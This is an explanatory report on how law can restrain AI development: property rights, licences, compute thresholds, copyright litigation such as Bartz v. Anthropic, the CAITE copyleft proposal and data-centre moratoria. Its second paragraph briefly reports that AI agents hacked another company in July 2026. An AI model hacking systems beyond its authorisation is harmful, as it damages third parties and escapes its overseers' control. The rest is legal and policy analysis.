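# Restraining AI development by law: property rights, licences and statutory limits

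## What the law can take hold of in an AI project

Restraining AI development by law means using legal instruments to slow, stop or place conditions on the building of advanced AI. Some of these instruments, such as copyright, planning rules and export control, are much older than AI. Others are statutes and bills written for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. By early December 2026, the United States had used an export licence to take a released model offline, but Congress had enacted no statute on frontier AI. The European Union had the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models along with much else.

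The question became pressing in 2026. In July, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face, and in September the heads of several leading laboratories called for a slower pace, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* President Trump dismissed the calls, and the accord he signed with six industry leaders that month was voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Voters then gave Democrats both houses of Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December, each of which would let the government block dangerous models.

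### The parts of a project

A large AI model begins as a network of numbers set at random. The developer gathers enormous quantities of text, images and other data, feeds them through the network on thousands of specialised chips, and adjusts the numbers after each batch so that the network's predictions improve. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months. The developer then usually fine-tunes the model on selected examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

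The law can restrain an AI project through its training data, data centres and chips. Much of the training data belongs to other people, who may hold copyright in it. Data centres need land, permits and a great deal of electricity, so local governments and voters can restrict them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Americans passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in the November elections. The chips are expensive and hard to make, and a government can control their sale and export as it does with other goods.

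The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July to put frontier developers under federal oversight, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output. A set of weights is a file, so a thief can carry it off on a drive, and a developer who has published it cannot recall it.

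The law can also act on the company, which has revenue, directors and an address where a court can serve papers. The FRONTIER Act selects companies partly by their finances. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would face assessment by a government-licensed outside body. The law can punish a company's engineers and managers, bind them to secrecy or protect them when they report wrongdoing, but it cannot easily stop them from taking what they know to another employer or country.

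### Property rights, licences and statutory limits

The legal instruments fall into three types, which differ mainly in who has to act. A property right depends on its owner, who can sue a developer for using a book or a parcel of land without permission, or can refuse to sell. The state can also declare that no private person may own a certain thing. With a licence, the act is unlawful until a public authority permits it. A statutory limit is a general rule, such as a duty to report incidents, a cap or a ban, that the legislature writes and that agencies, prosecutors and courts enforce. Real laws combine these types. A licensing scheme needs a statute behind it, and the FRONTIER Act, which consists mostly of statutory duties, also contains a licence, though the outside assessor would hold it, not the developer.

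How much an owner can obstruct a project depends on the remedy. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, drew the distinctions that lawyers still use. When two people's interests conflict, the state must decide whom to favour, and the winner holds what Calabresi and Melamed called an entitlement. The state must also decide how strongly to protect it.

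Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. In an ordinary house sale, for example, the owner can refuse any offer, and no court will ask whether it was fair.

Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy an entitlement without the holder's consent if they pay a value set by a court or other public body. The clearest example is compulsory purchase of land (eminent domain in American law). Calabresi and Melamed invented a tract named Guidacres to show why a society would want such a rule. A thousand people each own one parcel there and value it at $8,000, so the tract is worth $8 million to them. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million, to have it as a park. Any price between the two totals would leave both sides better off. The sale may still fail, because each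 owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the $2 million surplus, and if enough of them do, the total asking price exceeds what the town will pay. A court removes this problem by setting the price, though it will sometimes set the wrong one, for instance for an owner with a sentimental attachment to the land.

Calabresi and Melamed's remaining category, inalienability, is the closest to an outright prohibition. It forbids a transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. Their example is a landowner who wants to sell to a polluter. The neighbours would lose by the sale, but there are too many of them to band together and pay the landowner not to sell. The state could tax such sales by the amount of the neighbours' losses. If that tax would clearly be too high for any polluter to pay, the state does better to bar the sale than to calculate the tax. Calabresi and Melamed added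 that some harms have no acceptable objective valuation, in which case the state can only ignore them or forbid whatever causes them.

A ban on building a technology goes further than a ban on selling land, but the argument for it is similar. Its supporters have to show that the harm to outsiders is too large, or too hard to price, to be remedied by payment.

Calabresi and Melamed's Guidacres example, in which a park requires land from many separate owners, applies almost unchanged to training data, because a large model learns from the work of a vast number of owners. If each owner can forbid the use, the negotiations alone could delay a project for years. The developer can instead treat the works as an expense to budget for if the law lets it go ahead and pay damages. One asset can also come under several rules at once. Calabresi and Melamed noted that a private buyer needs a homeowner's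 consent, while the government can take the house for compensation.

### Two senses of "licence"

Discussions of AI use the word "licence" for both a private permission and a public one. An owner's licence is permission from whoever holds the copyright, patent or other property. The European Commission (2025) uses the word in this sense in its guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which describe free and open-source licensing as a way of using copyright to spread a model widely. A licence proper is permission that a public authority must give before an act becomes lawful. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would create a licence of this kind by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

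Someone who holds one kind of licence may still need the other. A developer can grant everyone an owner's licence to its model and still break an export rule by sending the weights abroad. Similarly, the AI Act exempts some openly licensed models from only part of its paperwork, and the exemption ends once a model counts as one with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities.

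### Training, internal use and release

A company can train a model, use it internally and release it to others, and a law may restrain any one of these activities without restraining the others. Many instruments apply only to release, including the MONITOR Act's approval requirement and, for the most part, the AI Act. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted in a European Commission (2025) consultation paper, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

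Some duties start earlier for a model on its way to market. The European Commission counts a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's size threshold, and it can learn this well before training ends, but the notice does not stop the run. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, but it would also oblige large developers to publish how they decide whether to use a model internally. A developer that met this requirement would not need anyone's permission to use the model internally.

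A rule that applies only at release lets a developer build a model, keep it and use it to build the next one. This gap matters more than it once did. AP reports that frontier models now write their own internal code and do a growing share of their developers' work autonomously.

Developers can also release a model in two ways, by giving customers access through the developer's servers or by publishing the weights. A government can order a developer to switch off a model on its servers, but no one can switch off published weights, so any restraint has to come before publication. The FRONTIER Act accordingly lists the release of weights among the changes that may call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

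### Compute thresholds

Legislators need a way to tell a frontier model from an ordinary one before anybody knows what it can do. Most have chosen compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would be the car's speed. Compute suits regulators because developers budget for it in advance and outsiders can check it afterwards. Large amounts of it are also so expensive that a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

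For the usual kind of language model there is a simple estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are, roughly, the weights, and tokens are the word fragments into which developers split their text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token, with about two as the token passes forward through the network and about four more as the correction passes back.

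For a model with 500 billion active parameters (5 × 10^11) and 30 trillion training tokens (3 × 10^13), the product is 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk. This model is at nine times that threshold, but 10% below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26.

Suppose the developer then spends another 2 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Whether the model has crossed the second threshold depends on which compute the statute counts. Estimates of training compute often cover only the final pre-training run, and by that measure the model is still below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, which puts the model above it.

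Estimating training compute also requires choosing which parameters to count. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the sensible estimate counts only these active parameters. The European Commission's formula counts the total because it is stated for dense models, which use all of their parameters on every token. If the model in the example had 2 trillion parameters in total, counting them all would give 3.6 × 10^26, four times the true figure. The Commission also accepts any estimation method that is accurate to within 30 per cent. That tolerance makes no difference for a model at nine times the threshold. But if the threshold were 10^26, an estimate of 9 × 10^25 would not settle whether the model exceeded it, since the true figure could be anywhere from about 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26.

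A regulator can check a project's total computation by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's sample calculation for Nvidia's H100 chip assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and half of that in practice. At those rates, 20,000 chips would need about 105 days to perform 9 × 10^25 operations. A project of that size is hard to hide from its chip and electricity suppliers, which is partly why compute is appealing as a legal trigger.

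The counting rules still leave gaps. Developers often use a large model to train a smaller, cheaper one, a technique known as distillation, and the Commission does not ask them to count the larger model's training towards the smaller model's figure. A company could therefore keep the large model to itself and release a capable smaller one that falls below the threshold.

Compute is only a proxy for danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that many techniques applied after pre-training improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and that some are equivalent to more than a twentyfold increase. Small models trained on biological or chemical data can be hazardous at a tiny fraction of either threshold, and better algorithms steadily lower the compute that a given ability requires. The article concludes that a threshold should be used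 as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny. The AI Act uses its threshold this way, since a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The European Commission can also raise or lower the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official could only raise the compute threshold, so a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous would stay outside the law unless Congress amended it.

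### Four questions for every instrument

We can ask the same four questions about legal measures as different as a copyright suit and a treaty. What part of an AI project does the law act on? Who enforces it? Does it stop the work, or only delay it or make it more expensive? How does it fail at national borders?

A property owner who sues a developer for money will usually settle for money, and the developer carries on. An agency that can withhold a licence can stop a project outright, but it may also approve every application. The parts of a project differ in how easily they can move out of a law's reach. A data centre stays where it is, though its owner can build the next one in another county or country. Chips have to travel by ship or aeroplane, so customs officers have at least a chance of finding them. Model weights can be sent abroad in the time it takes to transfer a file. A national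 ban on training does not stop a foreign developer that has its own chips and data.

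## Owners of training data: Bartz v. Anthropic and the CAITE proposal

Copyright gives the creator of a book, song, photograph or news article the right to forbid others to copy it. Training a model involves copying, because the developer downloads or scans each work and stores it before feeding it through the network. Developers have mostly done this without permission, and copyright owners have sued nearly all the large developers.

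In the United States, the developers' main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including how far it transforms the original; the nature of the work; how much of it the user copied; and the effect on the work's market. If a court finds fair use, the developer does not have to buy a licence. Otherwise, the owner can ask the court for money, an order to stop the infringement, or the destruction of copies.

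### The ruling in Bartz

In 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and the writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Thubron, in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*, they accused it of downloading their books and hundreds of thousands of others from "shadow libraries", websites that give away pirated books. Court documents later indicated that Anthropic had built a central library of more than seven million pirated copies. The company had also bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and destroyed the originals.

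Judge William Alsup ruled on these acts separately in June 2025, before any trial. He held that using the books to train Claude was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). He also accepted the scanning of purchased books, which only changed their format. But he found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving pirated books to a collection that it would not necessarily use for training, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

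On this reasoning, owners cannot stop a developer from training on their work. They can only object to how the developer obtained it, and the developer can meet that objection by buying a copy of each book, as Anthropic had already begun to do.

Some lawyers think even this gives owners too much. The law professor Matthew Sag submitted *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) to the New York court hearing the copyright cases against OpenAI. He argues that getting training material from a disreputable source is not a distinct use that needs its own defence. He would consider it only as part of the fourth factor, market harm. If other judges agreed, owners would lose the separate piracy claim that made Anthropic pay.

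### What the settlement cost Anthropic

Alsup's ruling left the piracy claim for a trial in December 2025. American copyright law allows a court to award statutory damages without proof of loss, from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the roughly 482,000 books that the settlement eventually covered, the total could have been between about $360 million and $72 billion. Journalists wrote of hundreds of billions, which would be possible only if many more of the seven million copies qualified for damages.

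Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion. That is about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026), or about four times the statutory minimum. Authors and publishers divide the money after fees and costs. The company must also destroy the pirated files the agreement covers, as Thubron notes. It could keep Claude, whose training Alsup had already found lawful.

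Alsup then retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Some authors had objected that it was too small, but she said their complaints were "not grounded in a realistic assessment" of the risks and rewards of a trial. By then, authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. The first payments were expected in the week of 23 November, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. They would cover about 70% of each award, and the rest would follow after Anthropic made its final payment into the fund.

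In September 2025, the same week the $1.5 billion settlement became public, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement was about 12% of that funding round and 0.8% of the valuation. The plaintiffs' complaint had estimated the company's worth at $18 billion in late 2023, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge gives final nod to $1.5B Anthropic settlement; Lawyers’ fees cut again*, so the valuation had risen about tenfold in under two years. The settlement, which covered Anthropic's past piracy, was the largest known copyright recovery in American history, but investors evidently considered the amount bearable.

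A verdict near the statutory maximum would have been $72 billion, more than five times what Anthropic had just raised. Few companies of its age could pay that much, and the threat probably explains why Anthropic settled after winning on the larger question of training. But the threat was useful to the authors mainly as a way to get a larger settlement, because they had sued for compensation and would have received less if Anthropic had gone bankrupt.

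The case also shows how a class action can avoid the holdout problem in Calabresi and Melamed's Guidacres example. Anthropic did not have to negotiate with each owner, because one agreement bound everyone who did not opt out. About 350 authors opted out, according to the Los Angeles Times, and some have brought their own suits. Music publishers are separately demanding $3 billion from Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs and other works, which is close to the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work.

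### Other American cases

Because Anthropic settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's decision, and other judges need not follow it. In the same week of June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same district court ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) reports that Chhabria found fair use on the evidence before him but warned that "market dilution" could defeat the defence in a better-developed case.

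Market dilution is a broader harm than copying. A model trained on thousands of romance novels might produce so many new ones that the human authors lose their readers, even if no passage in the new novels resembles anything in the old ones. A developer could not remedy this harm by paying for its copies of the books, so a ruling based on dilution would give owners much more power than Alsup's did. Sag objects that the harm is speculative and collective, while copyright gives individuals rights in particular works. One novelist would probably struggle to prove what share of a general decline in sales came from the use of her own book.

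The first federal appeals court to decide a case on AI training and fair use ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence, though its AI was not generative. ROSS wanted to build a legal search tool to rival Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. When Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, ROSS obtained training memos that a contractor had written from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors attach to court opinions.

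The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held in September 2026 that ROSS's copying of Westlaw headnotes was not fair use. According to the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court found that ROSS had copied 25,000 headnotes to make a product with the same function as Westlaw. ROSS could have used the underlying opinions, which are free, but chose the headnotes because they were easier. The copying also harmed Westlaw's own market and a growing market for headnotes as training data.

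The case now returns to the trial court for damages, but ROSS no longer exists. The start-up, which made a search tool, closed in early 2021, almost six years before an appeals court decided the case. It said the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. Litigation over training data can therefore stop a small developer if the lawsuit deters investors.

The Third Circuit distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. The tool returned existing passages from court opinions, whereas a language model can write new text, which makes its use of the originals easier to defend as transformative. A National Law Review article points to a problem of circular reasoning that the ruling leaves unresolved. A market for training data exists only if developers need permission, which they do only if training is not fair use. A court that counts lost licensing fees as market harm may therefore be assuming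 that training is not fair use, which is the issue it has to decide. The article found no appeal then pending on whether generative AI training infringes copyright.

The most important undecided case is the group of suits by The New York Times and other owners against OpenAI and Microsoft. On 2 November 2026, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If the court found all of those works infringed and eligible for statutory damages, the minimum award would be $8.1 billion. At the price Anthropic paid per book, the total would be about $32 billion.

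The publishers have strong evidence of market harm. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive", according to internal documents described in Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*. Microsoft found that users of its Copilot chatbot clicked through to the sites of The New York Times and the Daily News at a rate 83 to 93% lower than users of its ordinary search engine. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and others have also paid some publishers for similar uses, which suggests that the material has a market price. Sag answers that a company may pay for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, even if no broader market exists, and that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet.

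The federal government has sided with the developers. In September 2026 it told the New York court that training generative tools on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability (Eslinger, 2026, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The judge does not have to agree, but a property right is an awkward way to restrain developers if the state that enforces it does not want them restrained.

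### Training in another country

Copyright is national. An English court applying English copyright law asks whether someone copied a work in the United Kingdom, and a developer can do its copying elsewhere.

Getty Images, an American picture agency, ran into this difficulty when it sued Stability AI in London. It accused Stability of taking 12 million of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability did not deny copying pictures from Getty's library, but said it had not done so in the UK. Getty hoped to prove otherwise, because some of Stability's staff and contractors worked there. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* recounts that Stability's poor records and complicated training process made it hard to establish what had happened where. At trial, Stability's witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training had taken place on cloud servers outside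 the country, and Getty dropped the claim.

Getty also argued that, even if Stability had trained the model abroad, offering it to British users broke the rule against importing infringing copies of the pictures. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in November 2025 because the model does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works", as quoted in Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*. On her reading, a developer can train a model abroad on pictures it has not paid for and then sell the model in Britain. Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal cannot settle whether training inside the UK would be lawful, because Getty abandoned that part of its case.

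A week after Smith's judgment, a Munich court took the opposite view of what a model contains. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Simple requests, such as asking for the lyrics of a named song, produced long passages almost word for word. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that the court found the lyrics were present in the model's parameters and that fixing them there was copying, even though they took the form of numerical probabilities. The court prohibited further reproduction and awarded damages.

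OpenAI has appealed. It says that the court misunderstood the technology and that its models learn statistical relationships without keeping copies that anyone can simply retrieve, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a model can learn general patterns from most of its data and still memorise a famous lyric that appears in it hundreds of times.

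The same Munich chamber went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music. Suno had trained its models in the United States on recordings it extracted from YouTube. According to its statement in DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO*, the court nonetheless claimed authority over that training, relying on a German law that lets collecting societies bring related claims together in one court. It then applied American law to the American copying and decided that it was not fair use. The court distinguished Bartz and Kadrey because the developers in those cases had not passed substantial parts of the training data on to users, whereas Suno's models produced close imitations of six songs in response to simple prompts. The order forbids Suno to copy the songs without consent, including for training, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte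 gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*.

This judgment is not final either, and its reach is limited. The German law on jurisdiction helps only collecting societies, so an individual novelist could not rely on it. The reasoning on fair use depends on imitation, so a developer whose model never reproduces its training data could escape it. Germany can act against Suno's business in Germany, but it would need the help of American courts to stop a training run in the United States.

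Copyright owners have begun to choose which country's courts to sue in. Axel Scheffler, the UK-based illustrator of *The Gruffalo*, has threatened to sue AI companies in Germany, according to Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026). Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the European Union's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright. Developers cannot avoid this kind of liability by training abroad, because it arises from what the model produces for European users.

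### Injunctions and the deletion of models

A copyright owner who wins in an American court can ask for an injunction, an order to stop the infringement. Until 2006 courts granted injunctions almost automatically. That year the Supreme Court held in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent case, that owners must show that they have suffered irreparable injury, that money would not adequately compensate them, that the balance of hardships favours an order, and that an order would not harm the public interest. Courts now apply the same test to copyright. The judge therefore decides, in effect, whether a property rule or a liability rule protects the owner.

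Owners of training data would struggle to meet this test. Millions of people use the leading models, so a defendant can point to serious hardship and a large public interest. The publishers' deals with AI companies help to show that unlicensed training damages a market, but they also suggest that the publishers would accept money.

Under 17 U.S.C. § 503, a court can impound infringing copies during a lawsuit and order their destruction at the end, along with the equipment for making more. The statute was written with printing plates, moulds and master tapes in mind, but it also covers "other articles" from which someone could reproduce the work. Model weights might fall under this section in two ways. If a model has memorised a book, a court could treat the weights as a copy of it, much as the Munich court did with song lyrics. It could also treat them as something like a master tape, from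 which the developer can produce copies on request. Neither argument works if training is fair use and the model does not reproduce the book. None of the American rulings described above ordered a developer to destroy its weights.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has obtained orders of this kind on different grounds, using its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In several privacy cases, it has required companies to delete both the data and whatever they had built from it. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed from its users' pictures. The next year, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers,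 agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement because it takes away both the unlawful data and what the company gained from it. A fine can be smaller than the profit from breaking the law, but a company that must delete its model keeps no profit from it. But the FTC's cases involved small products, and the companies agreed to the orders. A frontier developer would have far more reason to fight such an order in court.

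Deleting a large language model would be much more serious than destroying a few hard drives of pirated books. Engineers cannot remove one author's work from a model's weights as they would delete a file from a folder. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the disputed material. For the 9 × 10^25 FLOP model in the earlier example, this would take about another 105 days of pre-training, plus time for fine-tuning and testing. Meanwhile, the developer would have to withdraw a product that earned most of its revenue.

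This would still only delay the developer, which would keep its chips, its staff and what they had learned from the first attempt, and could buy or license replacement data. If it had already published the weights, an order would not reach the copies on other people's computers. A court also has milder options. In the Getty case, Stability agreed to block the prompts that had produced the disputed images, and Getty dropped that part of its claim. If a case involved only a few songs or pictures, most judges would probably prefer a filter to destroying a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

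### Scraping as trespass

Developers gather much of their data by scraping, which means using programs to copy the contents of web pages. A website's owner may want to keep scrapers out but often does not hold the copyright in the site's contents. On a forum, for example, users write the posts. One claim the owner could still bring is trespass to chattels, an old tort that protects movable property against interference.

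American courts have been reluctant to apply trespass to chattels. In 2000, eBay won an order against a company that was sending about 100,000 automated requests a day to its auction site. Three years later, California's Supreme Court rejected a claim by Intel against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the messages had not impaired its computers. Website owners now generally have to show that a scraper burdened their servers. Federal copyright law can also preempt, or displace, state-law claims that are really about copying.

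Atkinson (2026), in *In the Mood to Exclude*, argues that the courts have focused on the text of articles when the relevant property is the website. A scraper leaves the text where it was, but it can reduce the website's value by diverting visitors who would have seen advertisements or bought subscriptions. He notes that a standard summary of American tort law treats a loss of value as harm, even where the property is physically undamaged. He argues that a scraper that bypasses an adequate technical barrier should be liable, just as someone would be for opening a zipped backpack to copy the poem inside.

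If courts accepted this claim, fair use would no longer decide the matter, because the wrong would be entering the website rather than copying its text. A website owner could then refuse access whatever price a developer offered. But the claim would not help with data developers have already collected or cover pages their owners leave open to everyone. A developer could also buy the same text from another source.

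### The CAITE proposal

The plaintiffs in these cases mostly want payment. In 2023, Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed in *Science* that owners could exercise the same kind of rights to govern how people use AI. They called the scheme Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE). Schmit and Wagner also explained it for general readers in the Undark article *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*.

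Copyleft began with free software. A copyleft licence lets anyone copy and adapt a work on condition that whatever they make from it carries the same terms, so the condition passes from each user to the next without further negotiation. Creative Commons, a set of standard licences for photographs, music and writing, includes a "share-alike" option that works this way.

CAITE would apply copyleft licensing to datasets and models. Suppose a university publishes a collection of recorded speech under a CAITE licence, which requires users to assess the risks of their products and label any synthetic voices. A start-up may train a voice model on the recordings for free, but it has to release the model on the same terms. If an advertising agency then uses the model to imitate a celebrity without labelling the voice as synthetic, it has broken the licence, even though it never dealt with the university.

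Ordinary copyleft is hard to enforce in this case, because the university may never learn of the advertisement and would gain little from an expensive lawsuit. Under CAITE, every owner who adopts the licence would therefore transfer the power to enforce it to one quasi-governmental body. This body could fine the agency, issue warnings, recall harmful models or data, and reward companies that reported their own violations. It would also publish guidance and help revise the standards as the technology changed, without waiting for a legislature.

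Schmit and Wagner compare their proposed body to a patent troll, a company that collects patents to sue people rather than to make products. Such a company can be effective because it holds many rights and specialises in litigation. The proposed body would be a "troll for good", accountable to the community of AI developers. Schmit and Wagner leave open who would run it and where it would be housed.

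The scheme has force only over people who need the licensed material, because a developer that uses nothing from the pool has no obligations under it. Schmit and Wagner expect the pool to grow until holdouts find it hard to survive without the shared models and data. That is plausible for universities and small companies, which often build on other people's models, but much less so for frontier developers, which train their own models and can afford to replace what they cannot use. Anthropic, for example, bought and scanned books in bulk.

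Alsup's ruling creates a further difficulty for the CAITE proposal, because someone who does not need the permission a copyright licence gives can ignore its conditions. If training on a lawfully obtained dataset is fair use, a developer can train on a CAITE dataset without accepting its terms. The owner could ask each user to agree to a contract before downloading, but a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so it would not bind someone who got a copy from a user. The licence on models is also weak, because American copyright protects only what humans create, and it is uncertain whether that includes weights that a training procedure sets automatically.

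The source of the body's powers is also unclear. Owners can transfer their right to sue for infringement, but they can't transfer a power to fine because they don't have one. The body would need a statute to impose fines or compel recalls, and CAITE would then depend on the slow legislative process it was supposed to avoid. If the body relied on damages and settlements instead, it would have the same reason as the authors in Bartz to take the money and let the work continue. CAITE seems better suited to policing misuse among people who share models than to slowing the companies that build the largest ones.

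### Contextual copyleft and the SAIL patent pool

*The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related licence for open-source code, which developers use in large amounts to teach models to program. Traditional copyleft requires programmers who distribute software built from the code to share that software on the same terms, but it was not designed for models trained on the code. The Contextual Copyleft AI licence would extend the obligation to those models. It is meant to give programmers more control over their work and to discourage "openwashing", in which a company calls a model open while withholding important parts of it.

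A company would have to either avoid the licensed code, losing some training data, or open its model irrevocably. As a restraint on dangerous AI, the licence could therefore do harm as well as good. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge in the version published in 2026 that open-source AI carries a higher risk of misuse, and they support the licence only alongside other regulation. The licence also has the same problem as CAITE, because programmers can impose conditions on training only if training requires their permission.

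The largest recent effort to pool rights in AI has the opposite aim. In April 2026, nine companies, including some of the best known in the field, launched the Shared AI License (SAIL) Foundation, a patent pool in which companies let one another use their patents. Pools are common where a single product uses many inventions, as with the MPEG-2 video compression standard. Without one, each patent holder could obstruct the others, like the landowners of Guidacres.

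Members of SAIL receive a worldwide, royalty-free licence to one another's patents on foundation models (large models trained on broad data) and supporting software, according to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026). Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. For a frontier developer, this is a trivial price for protection against patent lawsuits from eight competitors. The licence does not cover copyright or outsiders' patents, so an author or a patent troll could still sue a member.

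## Land and power: moratoria on data centres

A developer cannot train a large model without a building full of chips and the electricity to run them, though it can replace a disputed book in its training data with another. Cities and states have long controlled the use of land and power, so they can reject a data centre on the same grounds as a warehouse or a factory, without a statute on AI.

### Zoning, permits and grid connections

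A developer needs several licences from public authorities to build a data centre, and zoning usually comes first. A city or county divides its land into districts and lists what owners may build in each. If the list for a district leaves out data centres, the developer has to ask for a change or a special permit, which officials can refuse or grant with conditions, for example on noise. The developer also needs a building permit, which confirms that the plans meet construction codes. State environmental agencies issue further permits for wastewater, storm runoff and generator exhaust.

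Neighbours can also sue for nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the use of their land, for instance by noise or fumes. Such suits are a weaker restraint, because judges hesitate to close an expensive facility that is already running. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court accepted that a cement plant was a nuisance but let it keep operating if it paid the neighbours for the permanent damage. The neighbours were protected only by what Calabresi and Melamed call a liability rule. A court would probably treat a data centre worth billions of dollars the same way.

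Connecting to the electricity grid can delay a project even after it has its permits. A large campus can use as much power as a city, so before connecting it, the grid operator studies whether the grid's lines and generators can carry the load. In most of Texas, that operator is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). A 2025 state law sets special rules there for users of 75 megawatts (MW) or more, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). They must prove control of a site, commit money and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas before ERCOT will study the project. To enter ERCOT's first group study, most large projects had to put up $50,000 per MW by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 1,000 MW campus, that is $50 million.

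Most of these controls work only before construction. Once a developer has its approvals, state law often protects those approvals from later restrictions as "vested rights", according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A new local rule therefore tends to affect future proposals more than data centres that already have approval.

### The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

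In March 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, a bill to halt data centre construction nationwide. The Senate referred it to its commerce committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, though Sanders could introduce it again.

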